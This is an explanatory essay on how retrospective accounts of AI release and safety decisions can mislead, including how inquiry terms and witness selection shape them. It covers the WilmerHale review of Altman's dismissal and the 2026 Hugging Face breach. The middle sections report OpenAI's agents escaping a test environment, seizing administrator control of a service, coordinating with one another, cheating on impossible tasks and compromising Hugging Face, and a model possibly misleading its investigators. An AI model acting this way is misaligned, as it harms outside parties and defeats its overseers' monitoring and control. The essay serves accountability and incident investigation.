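# Bias in retrospective accounts of AI release and safety decisions, and how to correct it

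## What these accounts are and how they can mislead

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry into the board's dismissal and reinstatement of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to the summary, the inquiry found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, and who had since left the board, gave a fuller account on a podcast. She said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked, according to the transcript accompanying Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board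 member*.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because Toner and WilmerHale agree on the cause. In December 2023 Toner had told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). But if a board cannot rely on what it hears about safety checks, a problem of trust is also a problem of safety, and someone who read only OpenAI's summary would not learn that safety checks were involved.

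A retrospective account is any later explanation of how people made a decision, whether in an interview, a book, a company report or a courtroom. After an AI company releases a model, holds one back or suffers a safety failure, outsiders have little else to go on, because they were not in the meeting and most of the test results and messages stay inside the company. Regulators, other developers and the company's own later staff draw their lessons from the account. If the people who objected did not contribute to it, or if someone else summarised their views, those lessons may be wrong and readers may have no way to notice.

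### Who chooses the witnesses, who edits and who pays

A post-mortem is a written analysis of a failure, usually by the organisation in which it happened. An internal review is an inquiry that the organisation under review typically commissions itself, though outsiders may carry it out, as WilmerHale did. An oral history is a recorded interview about past events, typically made for others to keep and consult. Other common kinds of account are journalism, books and sworn testimony.

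| Kind of account | Who chooses the witnesses | Who edits | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-mortem | The company | The company, often with its lawyers | The company |
| Internal review | The investigators, within limits that the client sets | The investigators write; the client decides what to publish | The company |
| Journalism | The reporter, from those willing to talk | The outlet | The outlet |
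| Book | The author, from those willing to talk | The author and publisher | The publisher, the author or a grant |
| Oral history | The interviewer or archive | The interviewer; the speaker can often correct or close passages | A university, archive or foundation, sometimes the company |
| Sworn testimony | The lawyers for each side | Nobody rewrites the answers, but lawyers pick the questions and a judge limits them | Each side |

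A company that controls a review can still publish unflattering findings about itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI (2026) ran the review itself, with outside advisers and under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee. In the technical report that followed, the company conceded that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside research groups, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published reports on the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

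Outside authors may still have to submit their drafts to the company for review. METR (2026) described an informal understanding, for an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, that OpenAI would check the draft for confidential material but would not approve or reject conclusions about risk. METR reported that it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result. This is somewhat reassuring, but a detail that a company removes as confidential can also be the evidence for a conclusion.

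The client of an internal review can decide how much of it the public sees. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but a special committee of OpenAI's board hired the firm, received its briefings and released the summary. Transformer noted that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, complained that employees, the press and the public never received the report itself. OpenAI's summary was not wholly one-sided. It included WilmerHale's findings that the old board had acted within its discretion and had accurately stated its reasons at the time, as well as the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

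Reporters do not answer to the company, but they can quote only what people will tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information; they disputed this, and Balesni called the dismissals pretextual. None of the three answered NPR's interview requests, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a local station's copy of the NPR story. NPR worked from their posts on X, OpenAI's statements and an internal memo that OpenAI supplied. The Wall Street Journal got an interview. Its story, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes friction inside OpenAI over how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR's story does not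 mention this friction.

Witnesses in court speak under oath and face hostile questions, but lawyers decide whom to call. When Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, took the company to trial in 2026, his lawyers hired the expert who testified to the jury on nonprofit governance, Piedmont Exedra reported. Most people also know testimony only through a reporter's summary. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes her saying this about Musk. Bloomberg's version is probably a mistake, since Khaleej Times also quotes her complaint that Altman told different people opposite things, but only the recording could settle which is correct.

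### From the first tests to the board

A release decision involves many people, any of whom may raise an objection that a later account leaves out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that made the GPT-4o model flatter its users, describes the company's steps for ChatGPT updates. Staff run the candidate model on large sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced colleagues talk to it to catch problems the scores miss. Safety staff test mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and a bad result can block the launch. For the most capable models, they also check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and testers inside and outside the company try to get past the safeguards. Then a small number of users try the new version, and the company compares their ratings.

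Product leads and executives weigh all this and decide. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee. The three researchers addressed their open letter to both, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Other developers use other names and may order the steps differently.

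A tester's unease is probably the easiest objection to lose, because it comes without a number. Someone condensing a week of testing into a page for executives can report scores and user ratings quickly, but "it feels slightly wrong" takes longer to explain and is easier to dispute. The kind of test also matters. In 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop launches, so a tester worried about those areas had no formal way to stop one.

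Safety staff may object to a release timetable, and test results would not show it. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* reports that members of OpenAI's safety team told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into a single week before its May 2024 launch, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. A member of the team that ran the tests said that rehearsals had left enough time to finish, but that the work had still been squeezed and the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A file from that week could truthfully record that the team completed every test without mentioning these objections.

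Some people don't object to a decision because nobody tells them about it. Many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had been released in November 2022, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted. Toner testified at trial in 2026 that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). If a later author finds no objection from the safety staff or the board, that does not show that they consented.

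The board relies heavily on the chief executive for information, whom Toner called its "main conduit to the company". Altman disputes her account of how he used that position. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### Biases in who speaks and what they remember

Selection bias is error that arises when the people an investigator hears from differ systematically from those the investigator doesn't. If a post-mortem draws only on interviews with staff the launch team suggests, the answers will lean towards people who favoured the launch. Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which the investigator hears only from those who stayed. For example, a history of the Hugging Face investigation that drew only on OpenAI's current staff would leave out Korbak, who was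 the technical contact for METR and Redwood and one of the people who knew the investigation best.

Even if an account included everyone involved, they would all know how things turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to recall it as having been more predictable than it was. In the press account that Willison quoted, staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and nobody guessed above 100,000. It reached a million users within five days. An employee who now recalls that everyone expected a sensation is remembering the launch in light of that later figure. The bias can also favour dissenters. After a failure, colleagues may remember doubts that they never voiced, and recall one person's objection as general unease that the company ignored.

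Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. It differs from hindsight bias, which affects memory. In 2019, OpenAI released its text model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. A critic who calls that overcautious merely because no disaster followed is showing outcome bias.

Self-justification is the habit of explaining one's own past conduct so that it looks reasonable, to oneself as much as to others. It may have affected both sides of a dispute over GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who worked on the model's staged release, accused OpenAI in 2025 of rewriting its history, and he and the company each had past choices to defend. Torbet reports in *OpenAI showing a ‘very dangerous mentality’ regarding safety, expert warns* that OpenAI had described gradual release as something it learned after GPT-2, and that Brundage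 replied that GPT-2 was itself released gradually, with lessons shared at each step. Readers can settle part of this dispute by checking when OpenAI published each version of the model, but those dates don't show whether the caution was wise.

### Absent, silent or left out

A dissenter is someone who objected before anyone knew the outcome, whether or not they later left. Dissent can go missing from an account in three ways, which people often treat as one.

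People who disagreed with a decision may have since left the company, so an investigator who wants their evidence has to find them. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on the risks of powerful AI, left in May 2024. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, and Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) reports that neither man signed the open letter on safety and whistleblowing that a group of current and former staff published that June.

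Some dissenters stay at the company but don't speak openly. Several people who still worked at OpenAI endorsed that letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to one of its organisers. Such fear also makes counts of supporters unreliable. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded to Toner's podcast by saying that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Toner's explanation was that staff had heard the company would otherwise collapse, that some stood to make money from a coming share sale, and that people who had seen Altman retaliate were afraid to hold out. She may be wrong about the proportions, but nobody can tell from a signature whether the signer was convinced or frightened. After the dismissals of 2026, Wang said she worried "employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires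 three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but interviewers face the same difficulty if staff merely believe that it has.

An author can also hear from a dissenter and leave out what they said. Toner and McCauley took part in WilmerHale's inquiry, according to a reply by Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers that The Decoder reported. The published summary attributes no evidence to either of them and does not mention the ChatGPT launch or inaccurate reports about safety processes. WilmerHale may have examined those complaints and rejected them, or accepted them and counted them as part of the lost trust, but outsiders cannot tell. More interviews would not have helped, because the gap arose afterwards, when someone decided what to publish.

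### Why departed staff can mislead too

Departed staff are people who took part in a decision and have since left the organisation, willingly or not. Including their testimony does not by itself make an account accurate. Some work for rivals. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his suit sought tens of billions of dollars and Altman's removal. Bloomberg Government reported OpenAI's argument that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. Others may have a grievance, as Toner lost her seat when Altman returned and the three researchers lost their jobs. Their accounts may still be true, but these interests and grievances are reasons to check them against other sources.

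They may also know only part of what happened, sometimes even in their own cases. Korbak said he was given his reasons orally, with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished the whole thing had been a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, which suggests he was guessing. OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details, so nobody outside can check either version.

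A person who has seen many incidents may also see them as a single pattern. Toner testified that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Newsday reported. She had said in 2024 that Altman could always give an innocuous explanation for any one episode, according to Fortune (2024). A witness who is sure of a pattern may fit ordinary slips into it, but an investigator who judges each episode separately may clear them all and miss a real pattern.

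Much of what departed people report is also second-hand. McCauley testified that she and other directors "heard reports" of Altman and the co-founder Greg Brockman calling employees about an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner knows first-hand how she learned of ChatGPT, but her account of how executives experienced Altman relays what two of them told the board, with screenshots, in October 2023. She says both have since played it down. Transformer took one of the two to be Murati. If that is right, Murati's 2026 testimony that Altman had at times been deceptive with her supports Toner's account more than McCauley's agreement does, because McCauley sat on the same board as Toner and would have heard the same complaints from the same people.

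## Choosing the investigator and setting the terms

An inquiry's terms of reference are written rules that limit which questions it asks, which dates it covers, what the investigators may see, and who may edit and publish the result. The organisation under review usually sets them before the first interview. They can shape the finished account more than any witness's testimony, because they determine what the investigators ask and how much of the findings others can read.

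### What the terms have to settle

Whoever appoints the investigators can usually also narrow their work, end it, or decline to hire them again, so the safest person to appoint them is someone whose own conduct is not in question. That person is hard to find inside a company because the board has often approved the decision under review. Directors who joined later don't have that decision to defend, but the way they got their seats may give them a stake in the result.

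Payment matters for the same reason, but investigators can also depend on a company in other ways. A law firm hopes the company will hire it again, and a nonprofit that charges nothing may still need the company's permission to test its next model. Asking what the investigators would lose by publishing a harsh finding is therefore more useful than asking who paid them.

Investigators can get every fact right and still mislead if their questions or the period they cover are too narrow. If the period begins after the first warning, they will describe the failure but leave out the chance to prevent it. If the question is whether anyone broke the law, they can truthfully answer no, and many readers will take this to mean that nobody did anything wrong. Good terms let investigators widen the scope when relevant evidence falls outside it, and report any refusal.

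If the company picks the witnesses, it introduces selection bias before the interviews begin. Investigators need the right to approach anyone, including former staff, and they need to be able to tell each witness who will see their testimony.

A company has fair reasons to redact some things, such as trade secrets, unrepaired security holes and personal details. But a right to remove anything that is not already public covers nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company. The terms can limit the grounds for redaction and allow the investigators to say that something is missing and whether it mattered.

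The last choice is whether to write the findings down. If nobody does, a later author has to rely on the memories of whoever heard them.

### WilmerHale's review of the dismissal

The directors who lost their seats in November 2023 made it a condition of leaving that someone investigate their allegations against Altman. They wanted a new board that could oversee the work independently. People involved in the negotiations told reporters in 2026 that the two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, insisted on controlling the inquiry themselves. Altman had proposed a similar arrangement in a text to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The board would be Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the one director who stayed on, and Taylor would handle the investigation. The text shows that the subject of the inquiry helped choose who would oversee it, though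 it is not evidence that Taylor or Summers favoured him.

The new board had also taken a position before the inquiry began. OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November and, according to OpenAI, the special committee retained WilmerHale on 8 December. A damning result would have pressured the directors to undo the settlement that had ended the crisis and given two of them their seats. After the review, the committee recommended that the full board endorse the rehiring, and OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board along with the summary.

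The stated scope of WilmerHale's review was fairly broad. It covered the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, and further issues that WilmerHale identified itself. But one employee recalled that the investigators who interviewed him cared about the few days of the boardroom crisis and had no interest in the history of Altman's integrity. The investigators also appear to have spent much of their effort looking for clear criminality. The employee could not know what WilmerHale asked anyone else, so his complaint is weak evidence about the inquiry as a whole.

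The published findings do fit it, however. When the old board dismissed Altman, it announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". WilmerHale found that the board had stated its reasons accurately, which establishes what the directors believed, but OpenAI's summary does not state whether Altman had in fact misled them. The summary lists the old board's faults: the directors acted in a hurry, gave important parties no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. It includes no comparable list of what Altman had done to lose their trust.

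WilmerHale heard from the people who had dismissed Altman, as well as from executives and the old board's advisers, and it had documents to check their recollections against. Some people close to the inquiry said that the investigators at first failed to contact important figures at the company, and one employee complained to Taylor and Summers. The investigators may have reached those figures later. Others said they were uncomfortable sharing their concerns about Altman because they saw too little effort to keep witnesses anonymous. If they held back as a result, WilmerHale learned less from them than the number of interviews would suggest.

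Toner and McCauley had complained that the public never received WilmerHale's report. People involved in the inquiry later said that nobody had written one. WilmerHale gave its findings orally to Taylor and Summers, who chose this arrangement partly on the advice of their personal lawyers, according to a person close to the inquiry. Taylor did not dispute that there was no report, and said that, given the briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report".

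Companies have ordinary reasons to prefer oral findings. An opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a written report, and some witnesses may speak more freely if their words are not going into one. But a company can publish more than the 800 or so words that OpenAI did. The outside firm that Uber's board hired before its chief executive resigned in 2017 released a 13-page summary.

By 2026, the people involved could not even agree on who had heard the findings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that an "absolute, outright lie". A written report with a list of recipients would probably have settled the dispute.

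In all, six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design seemed intended to limit transparency. Some of the lawyers involved replied that the review had been independent and comprehensive and had "followed the facts wherever they led", and Taylor also called it thorough and independent. They may be right about how WilmerHale gathered its evidence, but their replies do not address what happened to the evidence afterwards, and nobody outside can check them because nobody wrote a report. The lack of a report and the way the directors framed the questions are also why the public learned little of what the dissenters had told WilmerHale.

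### OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026 by escaping an isolated test environment. The company's technical report of 26 August covers a longer period than the outside researchers' report of the same day.

The chronology OpenAI reported begins around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent behaving in ways it should not have, including reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.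 On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI linked its own agents to it.

OpenAI fairly qualified its admission about missed warnings with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", since the alert of 27 June probably looked less alarming that day. The on-call staff may have given sensible advice. To judge that advice, an investigator would need the alert as they saw it, their reasons for letting the test continue, and the views of any colleague who wanted the test stopped. OpenAI's entry for 27 June includes the advice but none of this information.

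The responders on 27 June had already worked out that the agents were communicating with one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not recognize the significance of this in early July. The information evidently did not reach them, and the report's chronology also leaves out why. Perhaps someone raised it and a manager dismissed it, in which case the account would be missing a dissent. Or perhaps nobody thought it worth passing on, which would be an ordinary oversight. OpenAI said that it was still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing.

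The security firm CrowdStrike was one of OpenAI's outside advisers, and its tasks included validating key findings. OpenAI described it as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often hire experts through their lawyers because legal privilege may then let them withhold the experts' work from an opponent in a lawsuit. Whether or not that was OpenAI's motive, its statement that CrowdStrike validated a finding is weaker evidence than a report by CrowdStrike would be.

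### What METR and Redwood could examine

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published them in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), so outsiders can judge this inquiry far better than they can judge WilmerHale's.

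The terms allowed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a reasonable question, and the researchers concluded that impossible tasks in the test had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. But it was also the most likely of the seven to produce an explanation partly outside the model.

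Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether the company had investigated well and planned the right repairs. The researchers also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model gained a new level of control over an internal service that day, but the terms did not allow the researchers to check whether this had happened before. The period excluded the warnings of May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The on-call advice of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July fell within it, but the researchers could not examine either, because none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had decided. Someone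 who checked only the dates would assume that the researchers had examined both.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times story, gives the scope as a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, although nearly all the material that the researchers read came from 7 July or later. The newspaper is therefore roughly right about the evidence and wrong about the terms. (The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

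OpenAI at first offered the researchers two days on its premises, the only place they could study the agents' logs. Cotra said they stayed until ten each night. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this set in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and wider search, including some they already had. Cotra told the newspaper that their view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned some of the main facts about how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Under the original terms they would have had to report after two days, with less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

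That counts in OpenAI's favour, because it could have held them to the original two days. It also means the quality of the investigation depended on a decision OpenAI was free to make either way.

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming. They asked about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. These conversations were useful for interpreting logs but a poor way to find out whether anyone had wanted to stop the tests in June. Several of the nine also said that the models had shown a similar tendency since at least May, which was outside the agreed dates, and Wijk and colleagues recorded this in a footnote.

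There was far too much material for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told the newspaper that the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The researchers found errors they had missed for some time and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. OpenAI had thus supplied the evidence, the room and the model that did much of the analysis. The researchers argued that they could not have covered so much data in the time without AI help. That is surely true, but a longer stay would have made them less dependent on it.

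METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth. The credits are less worrying than a payment of the same size because they were spent on the investigation itself. METR's reliance on strong working relationships with companies is more serious. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged this reliance and the risk that a damaging report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

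METR reported that it had softened no wording in its earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, but this time the researchers edited for emphasis and tone, as well as structure and clarity, in response to OpenAI's feedback. Few investigators admit to such edits. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one way, since readers know to look for softened language, but they can't know where to look.

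OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the researchers to thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased some of the rest. Their private report to the company had included more than a hundred. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers negotiated wording to describe such cuts and stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement is an effective safeguard and easy to include. An investigator whose client won't allow one should probably tell readers so, if the terms permit it.

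The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. The two documents partly confirm each other on what the agents did during the attack, but OpenAI is the only source for the events in May, the on-call advice and the company's response. Because the documents overlap and came out together, they may seem to confirm each other more than they do.

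### The case for an accident board

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the organisations that took part, said that the outside investigation "only covered a small part of the things that went on here". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was putting it right. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the argument that trade secrets require such tight limits. She said that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

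Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, compared the investigation of the Hugging Face incident with the work of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their argument from The Guardian. After a crash, the operator must preserve the wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena evidence, question employees and bring in outside experts. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body with similar powers, limited to serious incidents with clear triggers and able to protect confidential information.

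METR had asked for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents or at least review them in depth. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Under the agreement, the outside researchers could not run the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the attack. The outside researchers could request further data from OpenAI's systems but could not search for it themselves.

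The researchers defended the investigation on the grounds that OpenAI had given outsiders access at all, and had done so early, while it was still working out what had happened. They credited the company with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions at a busy time, and they called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigations of this kind. An OpenAI spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to support later investigations better.

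The defence is persuasive if the alternative was no outside investigation, which it may well have been. Without METR's 91-page report, the public would know much less about what the agents did. But these terms excluded the question of why the on-call staff let the test continue. An accident board would also ask that, without needing OpenAI's permission, and it is the more important question for someone trying to recover objections that the official account leaves out.

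The precedent is also less reassuring because other companies can copy the limits along with the access. OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety researchers may be part of the precedent too. Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. Balesni, who was also involved in investigating the attack, said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ. OpenAI disputes their account and said the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside group. A company could avoid some such disputes by stating in the terms what its staff may tell the investigators, and by promising not to penalise anyone who follows those terms.

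### The assessors of November 2026

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. None of the agreements sets up a new inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but their terms show how OpenAI's practice had developed since July.

The most detailed terms in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are those for Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are better than giving OpenAI a right to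 remove anything non-public.

The rule on conversations with staff is more troubling. Apollo cannot publish information that rests on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a single employee can be mistaken and investigators should look for corroboration anyway. But if an objection was made aloud in a meeting and left no document, OpenAI would have to attest to it before Apollo could publish it, and OpenAI has the most reason to decline.

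Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo meets, and may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce, a research group that will examine OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour, will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the outside teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, and the article's tone is hostile, but these details come from the announcements themselves. Such terms bring back the selection problem that an outside investigator is supposed to remove.

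METR may set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than what METR had proposed for such assessments. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI will therefore still be the one to review decisions like the one to continue the test in June.

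OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. All three researchers the company had dismissed said its agreements with auditors fell short of Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's pledge.

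### What the law requires

In autumn 2026, no US federal law, none of the main state laws on advanced AI and no EU rule required an independent investigation after an AI incident. The existing duties mostly concern reporting, so a company that must notify a regulator can still decide who investigates and on what terms.

CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) explains that no US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model before it causes concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material to their investors, and every state has rules on leaks of personal data. None of these rules may apply to a company that discovers something alarming in a test.

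California, New York and Illinois have gone further and require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the three laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. The lack of a rule on evidence may do more damage, because a later investigator cannot recover deleted logs, however much access they have. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. The auditor may notice a poor response to an incident, but reconstructing the incident is a different job.

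Even the duty to report may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, found it far from clear whether any of the three state laws applied. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation either.

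The White House moved towards mandatory disclosure in October, after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies issued detailed guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents, but following it is voluntary.

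Several bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it was still waiting for a committee hearing in September. Senator Ed Markey's bill comes closest to the accident-board model. It would create a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with the power to subpoena witnesses, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported a bipartisan proposal.

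Markey's board would take most of the choices described in this section away from the company. But it would focus on cyber incidents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and it isn't clear that an attack on Hugging Face would qualify. A disputed model release or the dismissal of a chief executive would normally be outside its remit. The company will probably still set the terms in those cases, and readers can compare those terms point by point, as in the table below.

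| Choice | WilmerHale, 2023–24 | METR and Redwood, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the investigators | A special committee of OpenAI's new board | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood |
| Who paid | OpenAI, as the client | No fee; about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI |
| Questions | The removal, and related management and governance complaints | Seven questions about the agents and the test; nothing on OpenAI's own response |
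| Dates | No start or end date in OpenAI's summary | 26 June to 13 July 2026, on OpenAI's decision |
| Interviews | Dozens, including old board members, executives and advisers | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Other evidence | More than 30,000 documents | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, over six days on site |
| Redaction | No report to redact; the committee decided what to release | OpenAI could remove non-public information; the researchers stated whether important cuts remained unexplained |
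| Written report | None; oral briefings, then a public summary of about 800 words | 91 pages, open to the public |

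## Listing who took part and estimating what the missing could change

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people about Altman's dismissal, and METR and Redwood spoke with nine researchers about the Hugging Face attack. Readers can't learn much from either number unless they know how many people took part in the events and which of them the investigators missed. That requires a list of participants, ideally one the investigators draw up before the first interview, when they can't yet tell whose evidence will be awkward.

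### Building the list

Bleich and Pekkanen (2015), political scientists who proposed a reporting standard for interview research, advise researchers to decide in advance whom they want to interview. They suggest dividing the people involved into classes, then looking for different types within each class and for people who mattered at different stages. For a model release, the classes might be the staff who trained the model, those who tested it, the product team, the lawyers and policy advisers, and the executives who approved the launch. Some testers may have been outside contractors, and some may have seen only an early version that behaved differently from the released one.

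Most names will come from company records, but no single kind of record is enough. A calendar entry lists the people invited to a meeting, but some of them may not have come, and the organiser may have forgotten or avoided someone who should have been there. Approval logs are more reliable on who signed off each step and when. They can also show a change of approver, which may mean that the original approver was on holiday or refused to sign.

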